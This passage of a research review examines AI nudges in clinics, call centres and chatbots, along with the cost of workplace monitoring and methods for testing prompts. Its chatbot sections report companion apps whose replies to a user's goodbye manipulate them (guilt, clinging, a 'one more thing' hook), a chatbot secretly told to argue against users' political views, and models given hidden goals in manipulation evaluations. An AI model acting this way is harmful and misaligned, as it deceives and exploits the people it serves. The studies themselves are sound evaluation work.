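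A narrow prompt also interrupts clinicians less often. The Pennsylvania list held at most six names a week, while red alerts appeared in a third or more of Penda's visits. Mistaken alerts do less harm too. Only 35% of the patients flagged as high-risk died during the 40 weeks, but a patient who lives longer than predicted may still benefit from having discussed her wishes. By contrast, if a model wrongly flags a drug as unsafe, the patient may go without something she needs.

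The effect of a narrow prompt is also easier to measure. In Pennsylvania, conversations had been rare, the clinics could count them, and every successful prompt added to the same total. AI Consult may prevent a bad prescription for one patient and a missed anaemia in another, so no single count measures its benefit, and a broad outcome such as treatment failure includes many cases it could never have changed. The clearer result from Pennsylvania is therefore weak evidence that its prompts helped patients more than AI Consult did.

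A narrow system can also miss cases within its own task. In the Pennsylvania trial, 44% of the deaths were among patients whom the model had not rated as high-risk. And a system built to prompt one conversation can't catch an unrelated mistake, like the one a yellow alert helped Njeri avoid. She described seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, who seemed to have a cold. The alert suggested checking his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

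## Live suggestions to call-centre workers, and the effects of being watched

Call-centre work is easier to measure than a clinic visit. Employers log and time every chat and ask customers to rate it, so researchers can quickly see what a prompt changes. This logging also means that workers are watched all day, which may itself be harmful.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software firm. An AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 monitored each chat and showed the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those handled by the best agents. Agents could send, edit or ignore a suggestion, and on average they followed 38% of them. These nudges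 are less targeted than a phishing lesson, because a customer's message can trigger one whether or not the agent was about to make a mistake.

### A staggered rollout

The firm introduced the tool gradually. Each agent first needed a three-hour session with one of only two trainers, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would still get answers. In October 2020 about 5% of a team's agents had the tool on average, and by January 2021 about 70% did.

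Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. But the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour before getting the tool, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap predated it. Some of their rise from 2.0 to 2.5 may also have come from practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's change with the change over the same months among agents without the tool, and adjusted for time in the job. They found a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

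Managers chose who got the tool first and may have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. But the gain was larger, at 0.55, when the researchers used the date the tool first reached an agent's team instead of the agent's own start date. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, although the researchers had no record of who was in its control group and had to compare the pilot's users with all other agents. Favouritism therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, but the gain's exact size is uncertain.

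Most of the gain was in speed. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Customer satisfaction didn't change.

### Novices and experts

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Less experienced agents also gained more from the tool. Agents who had it and had been in the job for two months did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six.

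This makes sense if the software mainly passes on the habits of the best agents, who gain nothing from seeing their own habits again. The chats fit this explanation, since low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones.

Being free to ignore the suggestions did little to protect top agents from unhelpful advice. They followed more of the suggestions as the months went by, as their colleagues did, even though their work got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the suggestions may distract top agents or tempt them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

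### What happened when the software failed

An agent who gets faster may have learned from the suggestions or may only be copying them. Software outages helped distinguish these cases. The system occasionally stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours, as on 10 September 2020, when an engineer crashed it with a load test. Agents who had only been copying should have returned to their old pace during these outages.

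Compared with before the suggestion tool was introduced, chats were about 10–15% shorter when it was working and 15–25% shorter during outages. Agents who had used the tool for three months were much faster during outages than they had been before they had it, while those who had used it for only a month were not. This improvement during outages appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

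Taken literally, these estimates mean that agents worked faster without the suggestions than with them, which is hard to believe. Outages were rare, so the figures are imprecise, and customers who wrote in during an outage may have had easier problems. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been quicker learners anyway. The test makes it unlikely that agents were only copying the suggestions, but it is a poor measure of how much they learned.

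### A randomised trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial, which the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran for four weeks in early 2024. It covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, who dealt with refunds, returns and late deliveries. Alibaba gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

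Agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. These averages include many agents who hardly used the assistant. On an average day, an agent used a suggestion in about 29% of chats, and 18% of agents never used one. Dividing 7.9% by 0.29 gives a rough estimate that an agent who used the assistant in every chat would identify the problem about 27% faster.

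Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers still came back with the same problem within three days after nearly four in ten chats, as often as before. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change what agents were allowed to offer. If the rules forbid a refund, an agent may refuse it more quickly and pleasantly, but the customer may still need to complain again.

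As in the American study, weaker agents gained most and the best did worse. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by an estimated 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. Customers of the top fifth were also slightly more likely to return with the same problem. One possible reason is that these agents, who handle several chats at once, spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant, though the evidence for this is statistically weak.

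The size of these effects is doubtful. The lowest-rated fifth's average rose from 2.18 to 2.98, or 0.80 points, and the estimate attributes the entire rise to the assistant. But some of the lowest and highest ratings should have drifted back towards the average even without it. Comparing agents only with untreated colleagues in the same fifth would remove this drift, but the published figures allow for almost none. The true effects on both the lowest-rated and highest-rated agents may well be smaller.

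### Software that judges tone

Some call-centre software assesses how an agent sounds as well as what she says. Cogito's *Emotional connections make the best customer experiences* advertises live empathy coaching, and Uniphore's *What is Real-Time Call Center Agent Coaching?* describes guidance based on both the customer's and the agent's emotions.

These systems typically analyse the words of a call and features of the sound, such as pitch, pace and pauses. A model trained on labelled recordings uses both to estimate how each speaker feels. If the customer seems upset and the agent is talking fast, for example, a cue to slow down or show more concern may appear on the agent's screen.

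The inference is shakier than in a system that suggests replies. A flat voice may mean indifference, but it may also mean a cold, a bad line or an accent that was rare in the training recordings. An agent can read a suggested reply and see that it is wrong, but she has little against which to check a verdict on her own voice. (European Union law now bans most software that infers workers' emotions.)

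Cogito says its system has raised customer loyalty scores, improved problem-solving and shortened calls at companies such as MetLife and Humana. These claims come from the company selling the system, and independent controlled trials of such coaching are hard to find.

The nearest independent evidence concerns other tools. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describes Zhang and Narayandas's study of a company that gave its chat agents AI suggestions on different dates. According to Ni and colleagues, customers' sentiment improved and agents' messages became more empathetic and informative. But that software suggested wording and didn't grade agents' voices. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments in which AI callers collected loan payments. The AI displayed the required emotions more accurately than human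 staff did, but this didn't always bring in more money. Even if coaching makes workers sound warmer, employers therefore can't assume that results will improve.

### The cost of monitoring

All these tools need a continuous record of what workers say or type. Psychologists have studied such electronic monitoring since the 1980s, mostly in systems without AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of a larger review published in 2022, pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples, many of which were probably also in the first analysis.

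The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |

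Both reviews link monitoring to slightly more stress, and neither finds a clear gain in overall performance. If employers monitored half of all workers, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers, and a correlation of 0.19 would raise that to about 65%. If monitoring made no difference, the figure would be 50%. Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more misconduct, such as deliberate slacking, among monitored workers.

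The causes are less certain than the correlations. In Siegel and colleagues' review, the link with stress came entirely from studies in real workplaces (0.16), while laboratory studies found none (0.00). That may be because a student who makes paper planes for an afternoon has nothing at stake. But only three of the workplace studies were experiments, and employers may most closely monitor repetitive jobs that are stressful anyway. By contrast, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China and found that monitoring was associated with better performance.

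Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring combined with feedback, as in nudges, had a correlation of 0.27 with stress, compared with −0.02 for monitoring without feedback. However, all eleven samples without feedback came from laboratories and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the difference may have more to do with the setting than with the feedback.

### Help or appraisal

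Monitoring may do less harm if its purpose is to help workers improve. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Appraisal or profit purposes were associated with worse attitudes (−0.20) and developmental purposes with better ones (0.20), but the average for development comes from three samples and could easily be due to chance. None of the studies of developmental monitoring measured stress, and Siegel and colleagues had too few studies to test whether a helpful purpose reduces it.

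Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested both the purpose of monitoring and who does it. In one experiment, 157 students met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park. The researchers told some of them that an AI was monitoring their work and others that a research assistant was. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas, however well it was doing. The "AI" was a Zoom account with a suitable name.

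The students then worked alone. Those who believed an AI was watching came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. When the researchers asked for comments on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group. One student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate", although it hadn't measured anything. In a second experiment, both groups got the message in writing from an account that stayed in the meeting throughout. The gap shrank to 6.2 ideas against 7.7. Students also felt less autonomy under the AI, but this didn't explain why they produced fewer ideas.

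In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to quit.

| Purpose of the analysis | By an algorithm | By a person |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To give developmental feedback | 4.34 | 4.55 |

Presenting the analysis as help reduced the wish to quit in both cases and removed the algorithm's disadvantage. This may be because people accept tracking more readily if they believe that only a machine is involved, as Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found in related work. Presumably they don't feel judged by a machine that only offers advice.

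But these people were imagining a job, and their average answer was above the midpoint of the scale even for the most favourable version. None of Schlund and Zitek's experiments had an unmonitored group, so they show which kind of monitoring people dislike more but don't measure how much harm monitoring itself does.

Real call centres would also struggle to make the promise of help believable. At the firm Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's pay. They also warned that firms often raise their targets when too many agents meet them. An agent who gets faster by following the suggestions may then have to keep that pace to earn the same bonus.

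### Why a trial of messages misses the cost

Most trials of prompts randomise only the message. Alibaba logged the chats of agents with and without the assistant, and Penda's software silently checked the records of clinicians who saw no alerts. Researchers need such records to compare the groups, but monitoring then affects both groups equally and drops out of the comparison:

(baseline + monitoring + message) − (baseline + monitoring) = message

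Suppose agents' stress averages 40 on a 100-point scale without monitoring, 46 with monitoring alone, and 44 with monitoring and helpful prompts. If a trial monitored everyone, researchers would correctly conclude that the prompts reduce stress by two points. But an employer who introduced monitoring and prompts together would raise stress by four points.

The same problem affects one of the most encouraging results in the American study. Agents with less than six months' experience were about ten percentage points less likely to leave if they had the tool, from a baseline of 25%. This suggests that new agents liked the help, although the firm may also have given the tool to people it expected to stay. The result doesn't show whether new agents minded being monitored, because managers were already reviewing agents' chats before the tool arrived.

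An employer that would have to start monitoring workers to send prompts therefore also needs a comparison group that isn't monitored. It could randomise whole teams or sites and compare them on outcomes it can measure without the new software, such as resignations, sick leave and stress reported in anonymous surveys.

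## Chatbots that steer the people who use them

A chatbot writes directly to the person it is monitoring, whereas call-centre software sends its suggestions to a worker. Users tell the chatbot what they want, how they feel and when they are about to leave. A company can use this information to time messages meant to keep users chatting, covertly change their opinions, or protect them from overuse and self-harm. Studies of these practices test AI systems, unlike most of the phishing experiments.

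### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or adverts, so they profit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye. In its three sets of chat records, users said farewell in 11% to 23% of conversations, but in more than half of the longest ones. Heavy users are therefore the most likely to trigger a prompt that responds to a goodbye.

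The researchers audited six popular apps, using GPT-4o to simulate the user. They held 200 short conversations on each app, sent a goodbye after four exchanges and classified the reply. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) contained what they call emotional manipulation. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies.

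The most common type of reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the chatbot would suffer, hinted that the user would miss something, or described grabbing the user by the arm. A friend might also say "You're leaving already?", so the 37.4% figure depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The audit also doesn't show that companies designed these replies. Some apps host characters written by users, and a language model may have learned clingy replies from fiction.

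To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, and could then leave by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would want to stop using such an app.

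| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

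De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is consistent with the increase in messages after the "one more thing" reply, which kept people chatting for about 82 extra seconds. The multiple is large partly because the neutral goodbye called for no answer and hardly anyone gave one, while people had to write back to learn what the "one more thing" was.

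Much of this engagement also came from people who were trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, and some reassured the chatbot. Because the study told people when to say goodbye, it can't show whether a manipulative reply would keep someone who had to be somewhere else.

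Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the reply were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the chat more. The reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

The curiosity hook kept people longest and also put them off least. Users' displeasure would discourage a company from using the needy or coercive replies, but not the hook. Software tuned to maximise time in the app could therefore drift towards curiosity hooks, as Klenk's imagined health assistant drifts towards shaming. However, the ratings come from people imagining a conversation, and the neutral reply they read was a curt "Okay. That's all for now". The hook might have looked worse next to a warmer goodbye.

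### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

An operator may also want to change what its users think. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

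For 1,422 of the participants, a hidden instruction told the model to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The model was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, each of the 632 people in one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

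The hidden arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale of three questions, the hidden arguments had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

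One reason for the difference is that the trigger rarely occurred. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the hidden-argument group's conversations, and after five weeks two thirds of that group had never come across the subject. The researchers then gave every participant an economics news story and suggested topics to discuss, but 40% of the group still never came across it.

Rarity explains only part of the gap, though. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Had those arguments worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been:

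0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

The actual effect was about a fifth of that, so rarity cut the effect roughly in half and the weakness of the arguments cut it by a further factor of five. The sentences that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition didn't seem to make up for this. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings saw more than twice as many hidden arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

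The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many people had last met a hidden argument days or weeks before the measurement. Among people who had an opening for a hidden argument in the final 24 hours, the effect was about 0.10, which is three times the average but less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36. The researchers chose this comparison after the experiment, and they didn't assign people to that group at random. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

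Users who got the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by a little over 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues suggest that a company that tried this might lose customers. But participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users. They were also earning money for their conversations, so the study can't show whether they would otherwise have stopped using the chatbot.

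A smaller test before the main experiment was less reassuring. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly gave some of them a version with a favourable slant. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden influence can therefore work better when the user is already discussing the subject. Conversations usually gave the chatbot no opening to influence views on basic income, but someone who asks which savings account to open has already raised the subject.

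### Why winning arguments is a different skill

AI is now more persuasive than experts in open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change British participants' views by text. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics. The systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

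The AI systems won largely because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

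A chatbot that steers people covertly loses this advantage. It can't fit 37 claims into one or two sentences, and it would reveal its purpose if it kept returning to basic income. In an open debate, the person also spends a quarter of an hour on the subject and raises objections that the system can answer. A high score in such a debate therefore measures an ability that is of little use in covert steering.

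A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is as short as a hidden argument, yet it had a large effect, probably because it only has to prompt one more message on the spot, rather than change an opinion until a later survey. Similarly, a warning above a phishing email only has to affect how the reader handles that email, whereas a lesson has to be remembered until the next one. Even strong effects on opinion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Small covert prompts are therefore probably more dangerous when the operator wants an immediate act, such as a purchase, than a lasting change of mind.

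### Break reminders and distress alerts

Companies also use signs of overuse or distress to trigger protective prompts. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users "gentle reminders" to take breaks and said that its goal was not to hold their attention, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). The version for teenagers suggests a break after a set amount of use, 90 minutes within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

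OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes other prompts. One appears when a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid homework, and points to a mode that works through the problem in steps. Another warns against uploading private images. The company applies these settings to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 and anyone its software estimates to be under 18, so an adult can get them by mistake.

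OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its system detects signs of acute distress. In July 2026 it extended the alerts to cases where it bans the teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to its *Presentem el control parental* (2025). Meta has introduced a similar alert for parents, according to *Chatgpt trusted contact emergency self harm notification*, a repost of a news report.

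OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparable scheme that adults can opt in to. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may receive an alert and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason but none of the chat.

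The suggestion to talk to a friend is a nudge, but the alert is not, because the user can't dismiss a message sent to someone else. Under the adult scheme, users at least consent in advance and can remove the contact at any time.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires some of these prompts. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

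Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, reminding the user to take a break and stating that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

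Earlier drafts of the law went further. One, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required the "not human" notice for users of all ages. Another, described in a California Legislature analysis, targeted chatbots that give unpredictable rewards or encourage people to use them more. The final law dropped that rule. It requires an app to remind teenagers to take a break, but does not specifically ban the app from trying to keep them talking when they say goodbye.

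Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed further laws in September 2026 to protect children online, some of which limit chatbot sessions.

### Whether the protective prompts work

No published trial seems to have tested whether break reminders shorten chatbot use or whether distress alerts prevent harm. OpenAI's announcements describe expert advice and design choices but give no results for either feature. From July 2027, California's law will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the past year, but that count doesn't measure outcomes. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the software has become more sensitive, or because the app has grown.

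Users can act on a break reminder at once, which is an advantage. But time is a crude trigger, because the reminder reaches a student who spends two hours revising chemistry but not a lonely teenager who chats for an hour every night. Anyone who passes the threshold daily also risks alert fatigue.

The prompts could also backfire. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, replies that tried to stop people leaving made some of them angry, and a teenager might react the same way to software that keeps telling them to leave. A person who confides in a chatbot because no one else will listen might take "I am not human" as a rejection. And if users learn that a parent can be told when they talk about suicide, some may stop mentioning it, and then the crisis message wouldn't appear either. These risks are conjectures that trials should test.

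Some prompts may never reach the person they are meant for. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes a November 2025 test of OpenAI's earlier parental controls. The Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses in the age checks, as well as delays before restrictions took effect.

### Laboratory tests for manipulation

AI companies have begun to test models for harmful steering before releasing them. The most detailed account is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed the topic with the model or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again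 and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The model had a hidden goal in both versions. One version was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the other was instructed not to deceive anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or false urgency. A second language model counted these replies, but only in the policy conversations. Efficacy is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking to the model than after reading the cards.

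Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with smaller changes in belief, though the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

The model had its largest effects on investment choices and its smallest on supplements. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A company therefore can't test a model on one topic in one country and assume the result holds for others.

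Efficacy in this test includes every change of mind, even one caused by a sound argument. People who moved their money after a long discussion of two funds may have understood the choice better, so a high score doesn't prove manipulation. The difference between manipulation and persuasion by sound argument depends on how manipulation is defined, which is contested.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between tactics and effects. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on AI. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores didn't track how far people's beliefs had moved. A company that only filtered out manipulative phrases could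 therefore leave much of the influence in place.

Both experiments gave people a subject and required them to discuss it, so they measure what steering does once it happens. Velez and colleagues argue that evaluators should also measure how often people encounter it in ordinary use. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship and romance to future research, so their test doesn't cover how a chatbot replies when a user says goodbye. Adding that would take little work, since De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 short conversations per app to find steering there.

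## How to test whether the correction works

People who trigger a prompt have just made a mistake or seem about to make one, so they already differ from everyone else when the prompt appears. Comparing them with people who got no prompt can therefore be badly misleading.

Suppose a company sends two test emails to 1,000 employees. For each email, 800 of them have a 5% chance of clicking, and the other 200, whose jobs involve many urgent messages, have a 30% chance. Anyone who clicks sees a training page that has no effect. On the first email, 40 people from the larger group and 60 from the smaller one click. About 20 of these 100 people click on the second email, a rate of 20%. Of the 900 who didn't click on the first email, about 80 click on the second, a rate of 9%. A critic could say that trained employees are about twice as likely to click as untrained ones. The vendor could reply that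 80% of the people it trained didn't repeat their mistake. Both figures are correct, but the critic and the vendor would be wrong to attribute them to the training page.

These invented rates of 20% and 9% are close to the real ones in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, the study of university employees by Hydari and colleagues. The researchers tried to work out how much of this gap comes from lasting differences between people.

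### Adjusting for who clicks

Comparing each employee with herself, an obvious remedy, fails when her record is short. If she clicked on exactly one of ten emails, she can't have clicked on the one after it, so her record shows good behaviour after a click even if chance alone decided which email she clicked on. When Hydari and colleagues tried this method, a click appeared to lower the chance of another by 8.8 percentage points, a result they reject as a statistical artefact.

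They used two other adjustments instead. The first gives each employee's response to an email a weight:

weight = chance of her response, given her job and the email ÷ chance of her response, given her past record as well

Suppose people in an employee's job have a 12% chance of clicking on a certain email, but her earlier clicks raise her own chance to 24%. If she clicks, her response gets a weight of 12/24, or 0.5. A colleague in the same job with a clean record and an 8% chance gets a weight of 12/8, or 1.5, for the same click. A click therefore counts for more when the person's record made it less likely. After weighting, the people who clicked have similar records, on average, to those who didn't click. The researchers multiply each person's weights from successive emails and cap the most extreme results.

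Weighting can't remove differences that the record doesn't capture, such as how crowded a person's inbox is. The second adjustment therefore models lasting traits using stand-ins, including whether the person clicked on her first test, her department and the number of tests she received. One version also gives each person her own baseline. The table shows how much a click seems to raise the chance of clicking on the next email.

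| Adjustment | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 |
| Weighting only | 9.8 |
| Lasting traits only, with personal baselines | 1.4 |
| Weighting and stand-ins for lasting traits | 7.1 |

Two adjustments remove less of the gap than one because standard software can't combine the weights with personal baselines, so the last estimate relies on the stand-ins alone. That estimate probably still contains some lasting differences, which is why Hydari and colleagues treat 7.1 points as an upper bound. Their lower bound of 1.4 points is less secure, because weighting reduced the unadjusted estimate and might have reduced this one too.

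### The click and the page together

Even a perfect adjustment couldn't isolate the effect of the training page in these data, because everyone who clicked was sent to one. The estimates combine two effects:

effect of clicking + effect of the page = combined effect

A combined effect of 1.4 points could mean that the page raised the risk by 1.4 points and clicking had no effect. It could also mean that clicking raised the risk by 4.4 points, perhaps because nothing bad happened, and the page lowered it by 3. An employer should drop the page in the first case and keep it in the second. The study therefore doesn't contradict the San Diego trial, which compared people who clicked and saw a lesson with people who clicked and saw an error message.

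The pages differed between campaigns, which gives some evidence about how to design them. When the page had none of the features the researchers looked for, a click raised the chance of another click by an estimated 6.2 percentage points. When the page appealed to emotion or explained the mental shortcut behind the mistake, the estimated increase was 1.3 points. When it also urged people to report suspicious emails, the increase was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Pages that marked up the clues in the phishing email did slightly worse than pages that didn't.

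These results are worth testing, but nobody assigned the designs at random. Each campaign paired one email with one page, and only six of the 17 pages used emotion or explained the shortcut. All six followed emails that aroused curiosity, and people who fell for such emails were less likely to click again anyway. All six also marked up the email, so the 1.3-point figure for a page without that feature is an extrapolation from the model.

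The effect of a click also depends on the next email. A click raised the risk by an estimated 4.1 points when the next email used none of the same persuasion tactics, and by 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a familiar tactic sets off the same habit. But an accounts clerk may click on every email about money because she handles money at work, and adjusting for how prone she is to click in general wouldn't account for that.

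An employer could avoid most of these difficulties by randomly withholding the page from some of the people who click. A system that sends many prompts to the same person can randomize far more often.

### Randomising every moment

A micro-randomised trial randomly assigns each person, at many decision points, to receive a prompt or no prompt. The standard example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive people to walk. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain the method. In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 adults used the app for six weeks. Each chose five times of day when a prompt might be useful, such as lunchtime or after dinner, which gave 210 decision points per person.

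At each point, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6. Half of the suggestions proposed a walk of two to five minutes, and half proposed a shorter break from sitting. In a pilot study, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or coat, so the team raised the planned average from two a day to three so that people would see two. The app never sent a suggestion to someone who seemed to be driving or already walking, or who had switched the suggestions off for a few hours.

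The trial measured steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point. The average effect of a prompt at moment *t* is:

β(*t*) = E[Y(past, 1) − Y(past, 0) | available at *t*]

Y is the number of steps a person takes in the next half hour. A 1 means the app sends a prompt at *t*, a 0 means it doesn't, and "past" is the prompts the person has received up to then. E is the average, and the condition after the bar limits it to people who could safely receive a prompt. Nobody can both get a prompt and not get one at the same moment, so researchers can't know the difference for one person. But because the prompts are randomized, they can estimate the average difference by comparing moments with a prompt and moments without one.

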